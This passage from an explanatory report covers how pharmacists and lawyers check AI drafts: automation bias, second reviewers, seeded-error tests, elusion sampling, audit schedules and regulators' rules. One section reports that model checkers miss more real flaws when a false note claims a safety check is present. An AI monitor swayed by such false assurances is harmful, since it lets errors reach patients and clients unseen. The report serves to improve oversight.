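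In the first experiment, 192 laypeople recruited online answered four two-choice questions each, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. They then spent about seven minutes per question querying an early GPT-3.5 model, and could change their answers. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of the four.

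The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. That half scored 73% and the other half 69%, but their gains in accuracy did not differ significantly. In an exploratory comparison, the arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong. Offering some participants a bonus made no significant difference.

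For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, the participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

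Participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any one of the AI's claims made people more confident in its conclusion.

A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Because the group was small and not randomly assigned, its results can't show that the AI's answers held anyone back. Still, the AI's answers seem to have added very little to 20 minutes of searching.

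These participants knew little about the subjects, so they had almost no reason to stick to their first answers. A pharmacist who already knows that clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin has much stronger grounds for doing so. The models are also long outdated. But a junior reviewer checking an unfamiliar drug or foreign law may know little more than these participants did, and would probably do better to research the question before opening the AI draft.

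### Withholding a doubtful draft

The software can also withhold a draft when a rule detects a problem with it, as MEDIC does. The reviewer then sees fewer wrong drafts, but also misses any correct drafts that the rule blocks.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, seeing the model's answer raised physicians' accuracy by about 16 points when the answer was right and lowered it by about 18 when it was wrong. As a rough estimate, withholding answers would therefore improve average accuracy only if at least 47% of them were wrong. Thirty-eight answers had no citation that most physicians considered supportive. Of these, 13 (34%) were wrong, so withholding all 38 would probably have lowered accuracy slightly.

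That calculation counts every error equally, but a pharmacy might reasonably accept several unnecessary blanks to avoid one wrong methotrexate dose. The threshold also matters less for a rule like MEDIC's, because a draft that tells a patient to "apply" a tablet is almost certainly wrong.

A broad rule against answering without enough evidence can block many AI answers. Chanda and colleagues' system classified its evidence as sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 dermatology questions, even after up to three rounds of searching. If it had withheld answers to the rest, physicians would have had to answer more than half of the questions without it.

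The screen has to distinguish a withheld draft from a clean result. A pharmacist who sees an empty interaction list needs to know whether the model found no problems or did not finish the check.

### A second reviewer or a second model

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors, it is tempting to multiply their miss rates and conclude that only 4% of errors escape (0.2 × 0.2). This is right only if their misses are independent, meaning that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second. If both miss exactly the same errors, 20% escape and the second check achieves nothing. The general rule is:

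share that escapes = first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate on the errors the first one missed

Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second removes one cause of shared misses, which is deference to a colleague. That deference can be strong, as it was for the lawyers who signed briefs because someone else had supposedly checked them. But two reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

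Suppose two reviewers check work containing 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 obscure. Each reviewer catches 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the obscure ones, or 80 errors in total. Together, they miss almost none of the obvious errors but about 13 of the obscure ones (20 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is more than three times the 4 errors expected from multiplying their overall miss rates (100 × 0.2 × 0.2).

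Reviewers should miss fewer of the same problems if they have different jobs. One pharmacist could check the AI's list while another starts from the patient's medicines without seeing that list. But if both use the same incomplete medication record, both will miss any interaction with a drug that isn't on it. The main drawback is the extra labour. A second check of one minute on each of 1,500 prescriptions a week takes 25 hours, plus the time needed to settle disagreements.

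A second model is cheaper but can also be swayed by the first opinion. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI sometimes received the doctor's diagnoses along with the case. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the trial's preprint, explains that the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. A pharmacy that wants an independent second opinion should therefore run the model without showing it other answers.

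In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested models from four vendors as checkers of another tool's output. They gave the models code with notes from an analysis program, some of them deliberately false. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

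If drug checking works the same way, a second model will probably be better at removing false alarms than at questioning "no significant interactions". Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Liu and Gao got better results by having the model check each note in a separate request and then showing it which notes were false. Accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points for one model and by half as much for a second, though the smaller gain may have been chance. A pharmacy could try the same approach by asking about each drug pair separately, without mentioning that the first model had passed the list.

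### Training and warnings

Warnings and training cost much less than a second reviewer, but the evidence that they work is poor. Lyell and colleagues told medical students to double-check the alerts, and the physicians studied by Qazi and colleagues had training in AI, yet wrong advice misled both groups. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about bias did.

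In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu report a randomised experiment with 96 physicians that compared a general notice with a prompt at the moment of disagreement. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases and then saw advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians told that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for those given no statement. Accuracy was lower (49.6%) among physicians told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, but that drop could be due to chance.

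A fourth group saw a reminder about responsibility only when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and they were right 71.7% of the time. That is a large improvement for little effort, but each group had only 24 physicians. These physicians also changed their diagnoses more often than those who saw no statement. The results do not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so some or all of the gain may have come from accepting good advice. When physician and AI agreed, the screen moved straight to the next case, so physicians did not recheck mistakes they shared with the AI. Liu and Wu also warn that alert fatigue could weaken the effect over time.

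### Quick checks and long contracts

In a pharmacy that handles 1,500 prescriptions a week, a 30-second wait before each draft would add 12.5 hours of weekly delay. The most suitable choices are therefore those that take little time when nothing is wrong, such as precise withholding rules, links to the exact passage and prompts that appear only when there is a disagreement.

A pharmacy could also compare the model's list of drug interactions with one from conventional software and interrupt the pharmacist only where the lists differ. The two programs are likely to miss different interactions. Pharmacists could then reserve the slower procedure, in which they write down their own findings first, for new prescriptions in high-risk patients.

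A long contract can justify much more review effort. If a lawyer will spend 90 minutes reading it anyway, making notes before opening the model's mark-up adds only a few minutes. The lawyer can also check every edit the model made, so a confidence score would save little time.

For an expensive contract, a second lawyer could check just the definitions and the liability clause without seeing the first lawyer's notes. One lawyer could take each playbook rule and check the contract against it, while the other calculates what the supplier would owe after a £500,000 loss. A model could answer narrow questions, each in a separate request, such as "Which payments does the contract define as Charges?" Asking it whether the liability clause meets the playbook would risk repeating the first model's mistake.

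## Measuring and auditing the check

A pharmacy or legal department that changes its review screen or procedure needs to know whether reviewers now catch a larger share of the model's errors. Most review software counts how often people accept, edit or reject a draft, and managers tend to use those counts because they take no extra work to collect, but the counts don't measure the share of errors caught.

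### Counts that mislead

The pharmacists in the Chinese outpatient study accepted 66 of the model's 77 alerts, or 86%. Liu and colleagues point out that this figure shows what the pharmacists decided, not whether they were right. They accepted 61 true alerts and five false ones. The rate would have been the same if they had accepted all 15 false alerts and only 51 true ones, but they would have passed 11 inappropriate prescriptions.

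The override rate covers the remaining alerts, so it has the same weakness. It falls when the model improves or when reviewers stop reading. An edit rate counts a changed comma the same as a corrected dose. It also counts edits that leave the error in, as some doctors' edits to faulty patient messages did.

A near miss is counted only if someone catches it, although near misses look more like a safety measure and Pais and colleagues call their rate "a crucial patient safety metric in pharmacy operations". The table uses invented figures for a fall of one third, about the size Amazon reported for MEDIC.

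| | Errors reaching the pharmacist | Share caught | Near misses | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new software | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| After, if staff make fewer errors | 67 | 90% | 60 | 7 |
| After, if pharmacists check less carefully | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |

The last two rows have the same number of near misses, but in one of them four times as many errors reach patients as before. A pharmacy can tell them apart if it also knows the catch rate for the same period:

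errors reaching the pharmacist = near misses ÷ catch rate

If pharmacists record 60 near misses, there were about 67 errors in total at a catch rate of 90%, but 100 at a catch rate of 60%. A rise in near misses can also be a good sign, if pharmacists have started to find errors that they used to overlook. A manager who rewards low counts may teach staff not to record near misses.

A signed approval is the weakest evidence that someone checked a draft, because it shows only who approved the draft and when. The lawyers who signed briefs on a colleague's word left the same record they would have left if they had checked the briefs themselves.

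### Four better measures

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Known errors the reviewer corrects ÷ known errors in the drafts |
| Damage to correct output | Correct outputs the reviewer spoils ÷ correct outputs reviewed |
| Correctness of overrides | Overrides an independent expert agrees with ⁠÷ overrides examined |
| Gain over the unaided baseline | Score with the model − score of similar reviewers without it, on comparable work |

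The auditor should report separate catch rates for false alarms and misses. A reviewer who catches 90% of false alarms and 20% of misses would score 76% overall on a test with 80 false alarms and 20 misses, but 34% if those numbers were reversed. The auditor should also count an error as caught only if the reviewer fully corrects it.

Reviewers' mistakes on correct output matter because most output is correct. In the trial by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists wrongly rejected 0.8% of the correct fills that the classifier approved when they saw plain advice, and 5.9% when they also saw the histogram. Suppose the classifier approves 10 wrong drugs and 990 right ones. At the trial's rates, pharmacists would catch 8.3 of the wrong drugs with the histogram and 7.7 without it, but they would also reject about 50 more correct fills. That might still be worth it, since a wrong drug can kill and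 a recheck takes a minute, but the pharmacy needs both figures to decide.

A reviewer who rarely overrides alerts can still score high on override correctness. The pharmacists in Liu and colleagues' study were right in 10 of their 11 overrides (91%) but caught only 10 of the 15 false alarms (67%). A reviewer who made a single correct override would score 100%. An audit therefore has to examine accepted alerts as well.

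The fairest way to compare review with and without a model is to put the same cases through both. In Liu and colleagues' study, the two reviews gave different results for 35 of the 213 prescriptions. The review with the model was right in 33 of those, and the review without it in two. Because both reviews covered the same prescriptions, a difference in difficulty cannot explain the result. Each pharmacist used the model for one half of the prescriptions and worked without it on the other, which roughly balances any difference in skill.

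### How many known errors a test needs

Lester and colleagues' trial illustrates how little a small test can establish. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives these ranges for the share of wrong approvals that pharmacists caught:

- Plain advice, 23 of 30 (77%): about 59% to 88%.
- With the histogram, 25 of 30 (83%): about 66% to 93%.

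The ranges overlap almost completely, so the trial can't show whether the two displays differ in effect. The ranges should be even wider, because they were calculated as if the 30 decisions were independent. All 15 pharmacists in each group saw the same two images, so an unusually easy image would have made the task easier for the whole group.

To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *m*, a tester needs roughly this many known errors:

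n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

For a rate near 80% and a margin of five percentage points, that comes to 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 errors. A margin of 10 points needs 62. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 77% and 83% requires about 560 errors per display.

If ten pharmacists each review 25 seeded errors, the 250 results are enough for a decent estimate of the team's catch rate, provided the errors vary from one pharmacist to another. The results are of very little use for judging any one pharmacist, since a score based on 25 errors is uncertain by about 16 points either way.

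### Seeding errors safely

Airports have long tested security staff during ordinary work. Their software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the fake item; otherwise, staff examine the bag further.

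Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years, to find out how many images it takes to distinguish good screeners from lucky ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. When screeners caught fewer than 90% of the images, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. Averaged over the four years, reaching 0.8 took 214 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

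The test became less informative as scores improved. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first six months and 189 in the last six, because so many screeners scored near the top of the scale. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. A pharmacy that reuses the same few seeded errors will have the same problem, and may mistake its reviewers' familiarity with those errors for skill.

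Screeners who did well on projected images also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. But screeners overall caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the projected ones. Seeded errors in an AI draft may also be easier to catch than the model's own, so the best source of test errors is a file of mistakes the model has made.

The airport method is not safe to use on real prescriptions, and it exposes patients to risks they have not agreed to. Projecting a gun onto the image of a bag does not change the bag, but a pharmacist may rely on the AI draft to protect the patient. If a test removed the real warning about taking co-trimoxazole with lisinopril and the software failed to restore it, the patient could develop dangerously high potassium. Adding a fake warning could delay an antibiotic while the pharmacist calls the doctor.

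Invented patients avoid most of this danger. A pharmacy could run the test as follows:

1. Build a case from an old prescription, with new personal details and an error that the model has made before.
2. Put it in the ordinary queue, but block the software from printing a label, releasing stock or contacting a prescriber for that case.
3. Reveal the test as soon as the pharmacist decides, before anyone picks up the phone.
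4. Record the result and remove the case from the pharmacy's patient records and statistics.

If a pharmacy still wants to alter drafts for real patients, it should first get approval from an ethics committee. It would also need a hard stop, like the one at the airport, that shows the true draft and requires a fresh check before the medicine can go out. Drugs such as methotrexate and warfarin should be left out of the test. Checking prescriptions for invented patients also takes time away from real ones. If they made up 2% of a 1,500-prescription week, the 30 invented prescriptions would take an hour to check at two minutes each.

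Staff should know that tests happen, as the airport screeners did, but not which cases are tests. The message they get after a real alarm also needs care. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that it contains no projected item. Similarly, a pharmacist who is told that a flagged case is not a test still has to deal with the suspected error.

Seeding also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. People catch more errors when errors are common, so a pharmacy that seeds errors into 2% of its queue will probably record a higher catch rate than it had before. Airports count this as a benefit because it keeps screeners alert.

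The safest way to test contract reviewers is to give them a copy of an old contract with a new AI mark-up that contains known errors. Planting an error in a live negotiation is too risky, because a lawyer who misses it may send it to the other side.

### Sampling what nobody flagged

Seeded errors can test only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. To find problems that both the model and the reviewer missed in real work, a qualified person has to take items that passed without comment and check them from scratch.

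Lawyers have a well-developed method for this, from the exchange of documents before a US trial. Each side must search its files and hand over the documents the other side is entitled to. Software now sorts millions of files, so the parties argue about how many relevant documents it discarded. An elusion test estimates that number. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give a practical guide to the test in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026). Some of them work for Relativity, which sells such software.

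The tester defines the discard pile, draws a random sample from it and has a qualified reviewer read every document in the sample. Then:

elusion rate = relevant documents in the sample ÷ documents sampled

estimated misses = elusion rate × size of the discard pile

share found = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + estimated misses)

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. In Ahmadia and colleagues' example, 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. The search finds 55,000 of them and discards 900,000 documents, of which 5% are relevant. The elusion rate is therefore only 5%, but the search misses 45,000 relevant documents and finds just 55% of the total.

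In a 2023 patent dispute over neck-worn fans, *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, the discard pile held 590,706 documents. According to the decision, as published by FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones. That gives an estimate of about 490 relevant documents in the whole pile, but an estimate based on two documents is very rough, with a 95% interval of about 60 to 1,800.

A pile can contain missed problems even if a sample from it has none. If a share *p* of the items in the pile have a missed problem, a random sample of *n* items will contain none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/n, the rule of thumb used earlier, which statisticians call the rule of three. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 2%, a tester needs a random sample of about 150 items with no misses. For a limit of 1%, the sample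 must have about 300.

If a pharmacy handles 6,500 prescriptions a month and 5% of them (325) have a problem, a model like Liu and colleagues' would leave about 5,560 unflagged. If a senior pharmacist checks 300 of these and finds nothing wrong, the upper limit on the share of unflagged prescriptions with a problem is 1%, or about 56 a month. The pharmacy could therefore still be missing about one in six of the problems.

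That calculation assumes that the senior pharmacist never overlooks a problem. If the auditor finds only some of them, the limit becomes:

upper limit = 3 ÷ (items sampled × auditor's own catch rate)

Junior pharmacists in the Chinese study found 55% of the problems when they worked alone. If an auditor with the same detection rate found no problems in 300 prescriptions, the limit would be 1.8%, nearly twice what it would be for an auditor who catches everything.

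### A quality check that reported 100%

A legal audit from June 2026 found a much larger error in the usual way of checking a review. The law firm Redgrave ran two search workflows on the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one, a lawyer used a generative AI tool. In the other, 24 people read documents selected by an older kind of machine-learning software, which learned from their decisions.

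The standard check sampled the documents that the older software had set aside unread. The sample contained no relevant documents, which gave an estimate that the workflow had found 100% of the relevant material. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how anyone had classified them. *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the workflow had found 64% of the 73 documents the expert marked as relevant. Because that percentage is based on only 73 documents, the true figure could be anywhere from about 53% to 74%.

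Reviewers had read relevant documents and rejected them. The standard check could not find those documents because they were no longer in the unread pile, and the software used each wrong rejection to make its next choice. Redgrave's own explanation, quoted in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, attributes the 64% to the whole process, including the human reviewers.

The generative AI workflow found 88% of the relevant documents and took one lawyer 18 hours, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. It also flagged more irrelevant documents. Robert Keeling, who led the study, presents it as independent in *Results Are In*, but that piece appeared on the blog of Relativity, the company that makes both tools.

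The expert's answers were not entirely reliable either. Redgrave later showed the expert the AI's reasoning for documents that the expert had marked irrelevant but the AI had not. The expert changed 10 of them to relevant and moved six more to borderline. On the revised count, the expert's blind reading had missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron objects that nobody challenged documents the expert had marked relevant, and that no second expert judged whether the AI's reasoning was correct or just persuasive.

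Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a procedure that deals with part of this. The auditor first reads each item without seeing the earlier decisions. In a second pass, the auditor compares their own answers with those decisions, may change an answer and logs every change. For an AI audit, it would be sensible to send the changed answers to another expert who has not read the model's explanation.

The practical lesson from Redgrave's result is to sample what people passed as well as what the software passed. In an invented example from an ACEDS article, with five million documents, sampling only the unread ones gives an estimate that the search found 76% of the relevant material. Adding samples of the documents that people had marked relevant or irrelevant lowers the estimate to 37%. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter testing, but two federal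 courts have required samples from all three groups.

Some existing tests already do this. Sidley explains that the discard pile in the fan case included documents that people had read and rejected. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a software manual, describes a test that samples only the unread pile, but for anyone unsure which test to choose, it recommends one that samples all documents.

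### Adapting the test to prescriptions and clauses

Pharmacy prescriptions fall into three comparable groups: those without a flag, those whose flag the pharmacist accepted, and those whose flag the pharmacist overrode. An audit of the unflagged group alone would miss the man whose AI draft correctly flagged simvastatin and amlodipine but omitted clarithromycin, because his prescription had a flag. The auditor therefore needs to sample from all three groups and check the whole medication list each time, not just the alert.

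Contracts are harder to sample because problems often involve several clauses. If an auditor reads 300 of a legal department's 12,000 unflagged clauses at random and finds no problems, the auditor could put the upper limit on faulty clauses at 1%, or 120 clauses. But reading clauses one at a time would not reveal a problem like the definition of Charges, and a missing clause cannot turn up in a sample of clauses.

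The auditor therefore has to read whole contracts, which at three hours each takes 90 hours for 30 contracts. Even if all 30 are clean, up to 10% of the department's contracts could still contain a missed problem. Combining a few full readings with a narrow test of many contracts may be better. For example, working out the liability cap in pounds might take 10 minutes per contract, or 25 hours for 150 contracts. If all 150 caps are right, up to 2% of the department's contracts could still contain a missed cap error.

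Contracts on the same supplier's form should also count for less than the same number of unrelated contracts. If 20 of the 150 share one template, they probably share its definition of Charges too, so together they are closer to one test than to 20.

### China's monthly sample

China already requires hospitals to sample prescriptions after dispensing, whether or not they use AI. A 2023 notice from the Shaanxi provincial health commission sets out the rule. At least once a month, a hospital must review at least 0.1% of its outpatient prescriptions, and no fewer than 100, with every clinical department represented. For inpatients, it must review at least 1% of discharge records, and no fewer than 30. The hospital publishes the results and uses them in staff appraisals.

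This sample is in addition to the ordinary check. China's 2018 prescription review standards require every prescription to pass review before dispensing. They allow software to help, but a pharmacist has to review anything it flags or cannot check. If a doctor refuses to change a prescription that the pharmacist considers inappropriate, the pharmacist records the disagreement and the case goes into the later review.

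Some places also use outside reviewers. *Antibiotic use and irrational antibiotic prescriptions in 66 primary healthcare institutions* reports that software in Beijing clinics drew monthly samples of prescriptions, and a team of doctors, pharmacists, microbiologists and managers from large hospitals reviewed them. In Shaanxi, large hospitals have had to review each other's prescriptions since July 2023.

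A fixed percentage is an awkward basis for an audit because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of items in it. The minimum of 100 applies to any hospital with fewer than 100,000 outpatient prescriptions a month, and finding no problems in 100 prescriptions puts the upper limit on the problem rate at 3%. At larger hospitals, a 0.1% sample with no problems is always consistent with up to about 3,000 undetected problems, because the limit for a sample of n prescriptions is 3/n and the hospital has 1,000 × n prescriptions.

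The unflagged group can be very large. *Descriptive analysis of prescription interception patterns* reports that rule-based software at the First Hospital of Jilin University screened 2,295,807 outpatient prescriptions in 2024 and stopped 53,259 (2.3%), leaving more than 2.2 million. In Liu and colleagues' sample from another hospital, experts judged 29% of prescriptions inappropriate. The two hospitals used different standards, so these rates are not directly comparable. But 83% of the Jilin interceptions concerned excessive treatment length or dose, while most of the problems in the other sample were drugs that did not match the diagnosis. A hospital that looked only at what its software stopped could get a very incomplete picture of its prescribing problems.

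Liu and colleagues used the 0.1% rule to draw their 213 prescriptions from October and November 2025. Their study probably comes closest to a documented audit of AI-assisted pharmacy review, although it used past prescriptions and no patient was waiting. Two supervisors with more than five years' experience judged every prescription without seeing the model's output or the junior pharmacists' decisions, and a deputy chief pharmacist settled their disagreements. The software recorded whether the juniors accepted each alert and timed each review from opening to submission.

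The audit had a gap that resembles Redgrave's. The experts reconsidered their answers only for prescriptions that someone had flagged, not for those that everyone had passed. Liu and colleagues recommend that any hospital using such a system periodically audit its unflagged prescriptions.

China's rule was designed to improve prescribing, so the standard review assesses whether the doctor's order was appropriate. To use the same sample to audit AI review, a hospital would also have to record the model's output and what the pharmacist did about it.

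### A routine audit

An auditor can work only with what the software kept at the time. The log for each review should contain:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The medication list or contract the model received, and the playbook version | A miss may come from an absent drug, schedule or rule |
| The AI draft exactly as the reviewer saw it | The same model can produce a different draft next time |
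| Model version, instructions and settings | An error may affect every draft from that version |
| The reviewer's own findings, if they wrote any before opening the draft | They separate the reviewer's work from the model's |
| The final version | Comparing it with the draft reveals each correction and each new error |
| Time from opening to approval | Long drafts with very short reviews deserve a closer look |
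| Each decision and the reason for it | An expert can later judge whether an override was right |

A model's settings can matter as much as which model is used. Liu and colleagues ran a compressed copy of their model to fit ordinary hardware, and note that compression may have changed how often it fabricated information. Review times also need careful interpretation because they include interruptions, such as a pharmacist answering the phone.

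Software should draw the sample at random, and the auditor should not be the person who did the original review or that person's manager. A small pharmacy or legal team could exchange samples with another, subject to confidentiality. The table gives a suggested schedule for a pharmacy with 1,500 prescriptions a week and a legal department with six lawyers. The quantities come from the calculations above, and no regulator or professional body has endorsed them.

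| Task | Pharmacy | Legal department |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 30 invented cases a week | Two test contracts per lawyer each quarter, with five errors in each |
| Unflagged work | 300 prescriptions a month | 30 whole contracts a year, plus the liability cap in 150 |
| Flagged work | 25 accepted and 25 overridden alerts a month | Every rejected edit, and a sample of accepted ones, in the 30 contracts |
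| New model version or playbook | A fixed set of test cases before use | The same |

The pharmacy would collect about 240 seeded errors in eight weeks, and the lawyers would take a year to collect as many. That is enough to estimate each team's catch rate to within about five percentage points if the rate is near 80%. The test contracts would take each lawyer about 17 hours a year at the review speed assumed earlier. The 300 unflagged prescriptions would take an auditor about 12 hours a month at the unaided pace in Liu and colleagues' study.

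Ahmadia and colleagues advise legal teams to decide before a review begins which results will trigger action. Otherwise, a bad result is easy to explain away. Suppose a pharmacy will tolerate one missed problem per 300 unflagged prescriptions. The table shows how often a monthly sample of 300 would reach each of two possible triggers.

| True number of misses per 300 | Two or more in the sample | Four or more in the sample |
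|---|---|---|
| 1 (tolerable) | 26% of months | 2% of months |
| 3 (too many) | 80% of months | 35% of months |

A trigger of four misses rarely causes a false alarm, but in most months it would fail to detect a tripled miss rate. A trigger of two is more sensitive but would cause about three false alarms a year. The pharmacy could use both, drawing another 300 prescriptions after two misses and starting a full review after four. In a full review, pharmacists would stop relying on the absence of a flag and recheck the unflagged prescriptions handled since the last model version that passed its tests.

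A legal department that reads 30 contracts a year has too few for this kind of counting, so a single serious miss should prompt a wider search. If one contract has a cap of £18,000 where the playbook requires £600,000, someone should search every contract reviewed with the same playbook and model version for the same definition.

Severity should override the number of errors in a pharmacy too. If even one methotrexate prescription goes unflagged with a daily dose instead of a weekly one, that is a reason to check every other methotrexate prescription that day and to call any patient who has already taken the tablets home.

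## Who answers when the check fails

Regulators and courts in Britain and the United States hold the professional responsible for checking AI output, and some also expect employers to monitor the software. Their main rules don't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one, so a pharmacy or legal department that measured its catch rate and audited its unflagged work would be doing more than they require.

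### What pharmacy regulators expect

The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) regulates pharmacy in Great Britain. Under its April 2026 position statement, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy*, pharmacists and pharmacy technicians remain personally accountable for every decision they make with AI. They must understand a tool's limitations, review its output for accuracy and bias, and be ready to explain how they used their own judgement. If someone raises a concern, the GPhC may investigate whether the pharmacist or technician used that judgement properly.

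Pharmacy owners have duties too. At an inspection, they should be able to show that they checked the tool was safe and suitable, trained their staff to use it, and monitor it as part of routine quality management. An inspector could reasonably ask for an audit of missed interactions as evidence of monitoring, but a log of software faults and a quarterly meeting might also pass, because the statement doesn't specify what to monitor. It also doesn't specify how long a check should take.

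The Royal College of Pharmacy can describe good practice but can't remove anyone from the register. Its predecessor, the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, consulted the GPhC and others on a policy about using AI to support pharmacy practice, according to Pharmacy Business' *RPS launches new policy on AI in pharmacy practice*.

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the medicines and devices regulator, reported on 10 September 2026. It concluded that health professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI (Bone, 2026, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*). Its proposals are not yet duties. The government will respond separately, according to the page for the Commission's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026).

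US pharmacists answer to state boards, whose general rules on reviewing prescriptions apply whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft. California's board requires a pharmacist to review the patient's drug therapy and medication record before the pharmacy hands over a prescription drug, and to screen for severe potential problems. A pharmacist there who approves simvastatin with clarithromycin has missed the same interaction whether or not an AI draft omitted it. Drug Topics describes the US rules on AI in pharmacy as fragmented, and Utah has suspended some licensing rules for Doctronic.

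Hospitals also have voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, which worked on it with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and clinician group. The guidance recommends monitoring AI tools after adoption. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it remains unclear who in the United States has to validate the models and who pays when they fail.

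### The FDA's reliance on the professional

The FDA regulates some of the software that pharmacists use, but exempts other software partly because a professional can check it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces the exemption to a 2016 law. Decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or certain signals from tests and monitors.
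- It works with medical information, such as patient records and drug labels.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version was issued on 29 January, three weeks after the version it replaced. The agency's guidance has long given drug-interaction alerts based on approved labels as an example of exempt software, so an AI tool that shows the pharmacist the relevant label text may well be exempt too. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the January revision does not address AI.

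Since the revision, the FDA now considers urgency under the fourth condition, because a professional may be unable to review a recommendation independently when a decision is time-critical. It also considers the amount of automation, according to the National Law Review. The FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". The term presumably covers a doctor treating a stroke but may not cover a pharmacist with 45 seconds and a queue, although time pressure could affect both checks in much the same way.

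The fourth condition is that a professional can review the software's reasoning. A manufacturer doesn't have to show that pharmacists do review it, or that they catch errors when they do. The condition also applies only to recommendations the software makes, so it doesn't cover omissions such as the missing clarithromycin warning.

### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies existing professional rules to generative AI. The opinion itself is not binding, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. Under the competence rule, how thoroughly a lawyer must verify AI output depends on the tool and the task. The supervision rules require managers to set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them.

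The opinion also comes closer than most texts to requiring evidence that a tool is accurate. In its example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer may not have to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found the summaries accurate.

That is a sensible approach, but the opinion gives no sample size. If 20 summaries out of 20 are accurate, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The test also wouldn't show whether the lawyer notices a bad summary, because it measures only the tool's accuracy.

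In June 2025, the High Court in England held in *Ayinde* that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even when someone else did the research. The court compared this duty with a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee. In *Al-Haroun*, which it heard together with *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist.

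The court added that guidance alone was not enough. It called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures", and warned that future hearings would examine whether they had. Richards, Layton & Finger had a written policy and a training course when its false brief went out, so having both doesn't show that a firm's measures are effective. Results from seeded errors would be much better evidence, though the court didn't ask for them.

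Newer English proposals also rely on a responsible lawyer. In early 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure, consulted on the use of AI to prepare court documents (Pratt, 2026, *Lawyers using AI*). Its interim report favoured leaving most documents to the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them, with stricter limits on witness statements. These proposals, like *Ayinde*, concern litigation, but a lawyer who approves a contract still has a general duty of competence.

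### The EU's rule on automation bias

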